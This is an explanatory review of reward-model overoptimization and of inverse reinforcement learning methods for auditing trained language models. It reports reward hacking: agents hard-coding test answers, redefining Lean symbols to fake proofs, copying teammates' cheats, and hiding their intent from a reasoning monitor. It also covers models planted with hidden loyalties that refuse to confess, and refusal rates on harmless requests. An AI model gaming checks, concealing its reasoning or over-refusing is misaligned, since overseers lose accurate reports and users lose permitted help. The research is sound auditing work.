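Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search gets stronger. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones on its choices, and optimised against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the score from the stand-in rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed a simple curve:

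true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the responses have moved from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. Response quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls beyond that point. The peak was higher for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

In later work, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a larger reward model helped. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer. With a 72-billion-parameter model, response lengths stayed much more stable, and accuracy on a set of competition maths problems was about 3% higher. Plotting response length alongside reward during training is therefore an easy check, but it catches only score gains that come from longer responses.

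### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts trained behaviour

Training a language model against every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare them on benchmarks first. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response higher than three incorrect ones.

Malik and colleagues checked these scores against best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected responses. They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model against each of 17 reward models. The benchmark roughly identified the bad ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different base model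 than the language model being trained.

Later studies also found that reward models' benchmark scores were only weakly related to results after reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate reward model. The correlation between improvement and ranking accuracy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks for personal preferences had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. A benchmark seems to predict results better when it matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results across 17 reward models, while a benchmark of cultural awareness explained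 more than 60%.

One likely reason for the difference between the two methods is that best-of-16 chooses among the original model's own responses, which resemble those in benchmarks. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards responses that no benchmark contains, just as it moved Tien and colleagues' robots into positions outside their training data.

Shang and colleagues also point out that some errors do no harm. Training tends to favour responses that score above the model's current average, so if a bad response outscores a good one but both are below that average, the error rarely matters. Ignoring such errors usually made ranking accuracy a better predictor, though still a weak one.

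A grader's written reasons can reveal faults that don't show in its verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders that write out their reasons and whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point, and trained a copy of the same language model against each. The reward rose steadily for both copies, but one kept improving while the other got much worse at maths, coding and following instructions.

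The researchers then measured how often each grader chose the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the grader prefers the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. On one benchmark, the grader that caused the damage gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. A model trained against that grader could therefore score higher by adding bullet points than by being kind.

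Two graders are too few to establish that the reasons caused the difference. The measurement also relies on Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which wrote many of the reference reasons and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Gemini 3 Pro had by far the lowest rate of unsound reasons in the comparison, which may partly reflect its agreement with itself, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's.

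### Looking inside a reward model

Researchers can also edit the reward model's activations instead of the response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce flattery this way. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it, then removed it. They measured how often reward models that had favoured the right answer switched to the wrong answer the user suggested.

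Across five reward models and four sets of questions, the edit significantly reduced this rate in 12 of 20 cases. In one model, it fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set. In another, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on maths questions but fell on the other three sets. The direction therefore had some causal effect on the scores, but it did not isolate flattery well enough for an engineer to assume that removing it would fix the problem.

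Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for features without choosing them in advance. This network re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and people can often describe what makes a given feature active. The reward model SARM computes its score as a weighted sum of such features, the same form as the helicopter's reward function. Its 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.8 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 73.1 of a well-known conventional model twice its size, so a reward model can take this readable form without losing much accuracy on a benchmark. Someone still has to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it, and the name could be wrong.

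### Repairs and their side effects

Researchers can correct a biased reward model much as they corrected a vehicle's demonstrations, by adding comparisons that contradict the bias and training the model again. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated trait was labeled worse. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and kept the overall RewardBench score about the same. *RewardExplainer* left the better response unchanged and used a language model to add the suspected trait to the worse one. Three reward models then did better on two bias tests, with little loss of general accuracy.

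These figures describe choices between ready-made responses. Lamparth and colleagues show that training against a repaired reward can fix one fault and cause another. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

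They call this *reward bias substitution*. Traits such as length and confidence tend to occur together, and each is partly a sign of quality, so when one is no longer rewarded, training can exploit another. Adding a courtesy term to the driving reward also disturbed the other weights, but the engineers could see those weights change. Each of Google's corrections applied to one road segment, while retraining a reward model changes parameters that affect every response.

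Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a repair removed a bias, moved it or went too far, even if the engineer knows the true reward of every response in the set. The three outcomes differ only in what the language model writes after training. They survey 30 published repair methods and find none that reported the evidence needed to rule out that the bias had moved. They advise optimising against the repaired reward, starting from at least two language models, and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the new responses.

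### Agents that can change their own tests

An agent that fixes a software fault may take 50 steps before a test passes or fails, and the result doesn't show which step was wrong. Some developers therefore score each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on people's labels for each step of a maths solution and another on final answers only. Choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, the first picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the second for 72.4%. However, scoring steps gives partial credit, so an agent could settle for steps that are easy to get right, as Shang and colleagues' model did with constraints.

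A coding agent may be able to edit the test file or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, even though tests run by a program seem harder to fool than a reward model. A vehicle cannot redraw its own cost map in this way. Exact checkers can also have gaps. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One agent redefined the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

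*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of spread. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to write special code for the test inputs and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could pass the test only by breaking the rule against special code, which makes cheating easy to measure. The table gives results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments.

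| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The agents' parameters did not change during the experiments, so training did not make them cheat. A single sentence about how the system accepted work was enough to cause many of the first cheats. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. An engineer who tested the agent alone, without the sentence, would have missed most of this cheating.

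The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where the next agent could see how to pass the test. Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied cheats: the "accepted" label may act as permission, and the code supplies a working method. The results support both, because agents copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones but still copied many rejected ones.

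The evidence is less clear on how far cheating carries over to new problems and other agents. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

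Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

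Developers can also have a second model read an agent's written reasoning and flag cheating. Vaid cites Baker and colleagues (2025), whose monitor detected reward hacking in coding tasks. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, strongly optimised agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. They had learned to exploit the penalty as well, as happened with Tien and colleagues' attempted repair.

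Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive before then. When a cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat held cheating to 20%. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. Whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the copying is still untested.

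## Inverse reinforcement learning as an audit of trained language models

Testing a reward model directly requires a copy of it, but an outside auditor often has only the finished language model. With inverse reinforcement learning, the auditor can treat the language model's outputs as expert demonstrations and look for a reward function that would explain them. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on small models trained to avoid toxic language.

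The helicopter and vehicle engineers only needed a reward function that produced good flying or driving. An auditor of a language model already has the behaviour and wants to know the reward behind it, so it matters much more that different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations.

### Text as a series of decisions

Writing can be modelled in the same framework as driving. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the result of each action is certain because the token is added to the text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this framework to improve language model training. Wulfmeier had earlier worked on the Milton Keynes cost maps and Google's route planner.

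Developers usually fine-tune a language model by training it to predict each next token of an example answer. This is behavioural cloning, and it carries the same risk that small errors will compound. In one way the risk is worse for a language model than for a car, because a car can steer back into its lane but a language model normally can't delete a token it has already generated.

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted a method that adds one term to ordinary next-token training. The term links the probability of each token to an estimate of how well the rest of the text will go, and the program can calculate a reward for each token from these estimates. With the term set to zero, the method is ordinary behavioral cloning.

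Nobody knows the true reward behind a set of human translations, so the researchers compared the extracted rewards with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 with one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for maths problems. Rewards calculated from a cloned model had correlations close to zero. The researchers suggest that the correlation was lowest for maths because accuracy depends only on the final number, so most tokens don't affect it. These results show that rewards extracted from text can contain information about quality. But the demonstrations were example answers that the researchers wanted to imitate, rather than outputs from a model they were auditing.

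### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz and colleagues audited language models whose reward they already knew. They trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the models' outputs. They used non-toxic outputs from after training as good demonstrations and toxic outputs from before training as bad ones. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the numbers that the original model computes internally for a text. They adjusted the weights to separate the two groups of outputs, as in maximum margin planning.

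The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, and the reward inferred from the larger model classified 89% correctly. However, the researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity beforehand, so the program learned a distinction they had already chosen. If training had also rewarded short answers, this test wouldn't have revealed it. The researchers advise auditors of a model with an unknown objective to choose prompts that bring out the property of interest, so an auditor must already suspect what that property is.

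They also retrained the original models with the inferred reward. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4% at the start, 6.7% after training with the true reward and 6.2% after training with the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, because even training with the true reward had hardly changed its behaviour.

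The program produced a slightly different reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits a new task. It is less helpful in an audit, which aims to find the reward the developers used. The reward functions saved during one training run may also cover only a small part of the range that fits the data.

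### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, developed an audit called the Alignment Auditor. It replaces the single inferred reward with a probability distribution over rewards.

1. Give each prompt to the language model as it was before training and as it is after training, and pair the two outputs.
2. Turn each output into a fixed list of features by averaging the model's internal numbers over the text.
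3. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that the output from after training usually has the higher reward.
4. Start with a broad prior centred on zero, and use the pairs to calculate a posterior.
5. Split the pairs into five rounds, with the posterior from each round serving as the prior for the next.
6. Retrain the original model using the average reward from the posterior, and compare the result with training on the true reward.

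Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry choice model, as ordinary reward models do. The method treats the whole output as a single action, so it doesn't estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

The main experiments again used toxicity, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Bou and colleagues also tested two Llama models on helpfulness, treating an existing reward model as the true reward. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number. A perfect score is 1.

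| Task | Model size | Pairs ranked correctly | F1 score on single texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 billion | 75.2% | 0.751 |
| Toxicity | 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.847 |
| Helpfulness | 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.630 |
| Helpfulness | 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.645 |

On helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly, compared with half for guessing. Using a much larger model barely helped. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since training doesn't improve every output.

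Bou and colleagues measured the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which reflects the volume that the plausible weights occupy, on a logarithmic scale. For the smaller model on toxicity, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs hardly differed, at 76.0% and 75.2%.

The posteriors differed much more when they were used for retraining. The language model trained on the first round's posterior learned to produce evasive fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of continuing the text, and it ended up more toxic than the models trained on later posteriors. The models trained on the posteriors from rounds two to five wrote fluent, on-topic text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. As with Tien and colleagues' robot rewards, an auditor who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject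 the first posterior.

### Why the posterior tightens

In Bou and colleagues' model, the posterior shrinks whatever the data contain, provided that the program fits it properly. This undermines their reading of a shrinking posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is being resolved, and of a growing one as a warning of conflicting data. Each pair increases the precision of the weights (the inverse of their variance) by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the output from after training is preferred. The value of p(1 − p) is never negative; it is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%. If someone swapped the outputs in a random half of the pairs, the predictions would stay close to 50%, so the posterior could shrink even faster than with the real data.

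Splitting the data into rounds shouldn't matter either, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. A large difference between the results after one round and after five therefore points to more data, longer fitting or errors in the approximation.

The change in volume is also smaller than it sounds. The smaller Llama model represents text with 2,048 internal numbers. If each has one weight, a fall of 701 in the log-determinant means that the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29%. The 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 internal numbers and had a log-determinant of −1,285. Its typical weight was therefore less certain than the smaller model's, although Bou and colleagues count its log-determinant as an improvement.

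A posterior can also concentrate on the wrong reward if the features omit something important. Suppose training rewarded answers that cite a source, but the only feature is length, and answers with sources tend to be longer. Across many pairs, the model will appear to prefer long answers. With 100 times as much data, the uncertainty about the weight on length will be roughly a tenth as large, and the auditor will be more confident in the wrong conclusion. Features taken from a language model are much richer than length, but a weighted sum of averages may still miss a preference that depends on the order of events or on a combination of conditions.

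Bou and colleagues also report that the variance of the inferred reward had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. They conclude that the method knows when its reward can't be trusted. This correlation partly follows from the use of a weighted sum:

variance of reward = sum of (feature² × variance of its weight)

The features are standardised so that a typical text is close to zero on each. If the weights on two features each have a variance of 0.5, a text with both features at 1 has a reward variance of 1, while a text with both at 3 is three times as far from the centre and has a variance of 9. The program would give more variance to unusual texts even before it was given any pairs, so the correlation is not evidence that the inferred reward is right elsewhere.

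The variance can still serve as a warning sign. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance distinguished the affected outputs from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.70. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, but it was a weak baseline because it was not designed to detect irrelevant words.

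All these results come from conditions that make auditing easier. The outputs in the toxicity experiments were about 20 tokens long, and the researchers knew the true reward, so they could tell which posterior had worked. An auditor who didn't know the true reward could still have noticed the fragments by reading the retrained model's outputs, but a less obvious error would be harder to recognise.

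### IR³: taking the inferred reward apart

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to find and repair the parts of an inferred reward that lead to reward hacking. They started from the formula for the ideal result of training against a reward model, and turned it around:

score = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant for each prompt

In the earlier example, β was 0.5 and training raised response A's share from 10% to 45%, while response B's fell from 90% to 55%. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new share to old are about 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying their difference by β gives 1, the number of points by which the reward model had scored A above B.

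An auditor can't list the probabilities of all possible long responses, so Beigi and colleagues trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response from among four responses by the original model. They proved that the scores required for this task match those in the formula, except for the scale and the constant for each prompt.

The formula assumes that training reached its ideal result. Shang and colleagues' language model sometimes converged on half-correct responses even though fully correct ones received a higher reward. An auditor using the formula would wrongly infer that the half-correct responses had received the higher reward. The inferred reward describes how training changed the model's behaviour. It is useful for predicting what the model will do, but it may differ from what the developers rewarded.

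To check the method, the researchers trained language models against five known reward models and compared the inferred scores with the true ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the abstract's figure of 0.89 is the highest of the five. The top tenth of responses by inferred score overlapped with the top tenth by true score by 89% to 93%, which is useful to check because reward hacking happens among high-scoring responses.

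They also retrained the original model with each inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare the result with the audited model. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 favoured neither. In a separate comparison of methods, retraining with the inferred reward won 48.1% of the time, copying the audited model's outputs won 38.5%, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model, won 49.6%. An auditor therefore doesn't need an inferred reward to reproduce the audited model's behaviour, but can examine the reward's parts in a way that the copied models don't allow.

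Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the inferred reward as a sum of contributions from many features. They then collected examples of a known kind of hacking, such as padding answers, and flagged features whose contributions on these examples were more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that normally adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would be flagged if it added 0.5 on the hacked examples, which is three standard deviations above normal. As a control, they repeated the calculation on random sets of ordinary examples to check that the flagged features hadn't stood out by chance.

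They flagged 22 features for length and 19 for excessive caution. GPT-4o generated candidate descriptions from the texts that activated each feature most, and these fell into groups such as restating a point, adding unnecessary caveats and refusing in stock phrases. The flagged features distinguished hacked from ordinary responses with scores of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. Simple rules chosen for each kind of hacking scored 0.58 to 0.79 and did best on length.

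The researchers then retrained the models, either leaving the flagged features out of the reward or penalizing them. The table compares this approach with two existing repairs. The second column shows how far the reward the model was exploiting exceeded the true reward in a synthetic test.

| Repair | Excess of exploited reward over true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
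|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty on length | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM, which filters what the reward model can use | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features left out | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

These are large improvements, and general abilities stayed within 3% of the original model's. The results don't rule out the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues described, because each measure concerns a fault the repair was meant to fix.

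The method's main restriction is that it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor must therefore have some idea of what the hacking looks like. The method can show which features are involved in a known fault, but finding an unexpected fault requires another approach.

### Blind audits for planted behaviours

A blind audit tests whether an auditor can find a fault without knowing what to look for. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another person or program tries to find it. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, human auditors have found hidden objectives using tools that examine a model's internal activity.

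Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such audits repeatable in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool.

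| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
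| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Two techniques, having the model continue plain text and having it write the user's messages, came from earlier audits by Marks and colleagues (2025). Neither helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself. The gains came from having another model write many varied prompts.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in up to 87% of audits when the model learned the behaviour from documents describing it. When the model learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, most of the tools' advantage disappeared. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which case applied.

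Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and report that agents sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate its useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a guess. An inferred reward could have the same problem, because someone would still have to work out what a list of 2,048 weights, or even of named features, implies about the model's behaviour.

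The success rates in AuditBench can't be compared directly with the accuracy of the inverse methods. AuditBench's agent had to describe an unknown behaviour in words, whereas Bou and colleagues' program had to score texts on a property the researchers had chosen. None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench used inverse reinforcement learning. Testing this method on AuditBench would be a natural next step, since the original Llama model is available and an auditor could easily collect pairs of outputs from before and after training.

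Such a test would be harder than the earlier ones. Some of the planted behaviours appear only in particular contexts. If a secret loyalty affected one prompt in 1,000, the 50,000 prompts that Beigi and colleagues normally used would include only about 50 relevant ones. The researchers also planted the behaviours with documents and examples, not with a reward, so an inverse method could describe the change in behaviour, but there would be no original reward function to compare its result with.

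### Unknown objectives and long agent runs

Murthy and colleagues came closest to inferring an unknown objective in a study of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used a psychological model of politeness that assumes a speaker weighs three aims: giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the language model chooses among eight descriptions such as "not amazing". The researchers inferred the weights on the three aims from many such choices.

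Models that reasoned before answering tended to present themselves as more concerned with information and less with kindness. The inferred weights predicted held-out choices with about half the error of randomly chosen weights. This supports using the weights to summarize the models' choices, but nobody outside the companies can check the weights against the rewards used in training. If a model had a fourth aim, such as keeping the user talking, the method could only represent it through the weights on the other three.

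Nobody appears to have used inverse reinforcement learning to audit a language agent over a long run. The nearest work uses expert runs to learn rewards for training or improving an agent. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and refine reward functions as code until the functions explained expert demonstrations, including some from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. An engineer can read and run this code, so it is much easier to inspect than a list of unnamed weights.

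Other studies use reasoning or short sequences of tool calls. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that is learned from experts' reasoning and can also help locate the first wrong step in an argument. *rePIRL* (2026) describes learning the reward and policy together, because solving the full planning problem for every candidate reward would be impractical with a language model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses demonstrations of arithmetic problems solved with five tools, and tests whether the learned reward scores a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool.

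These methods would need changes before an auditor could use them on a coding agent that works for hours. The agents from before and after training may take different first actions and then face different files and error messages, so their later actions no longer respond to the same prompt. The auditor could compare complete runs instead, but would then have far fewer comparisons and couldn't tell which steps had earned the reward. The features would also have to record whether the agent had edited the tests. Otherwise a real fix and a cheat could receive the same inferred reward, because both end with passing tests.
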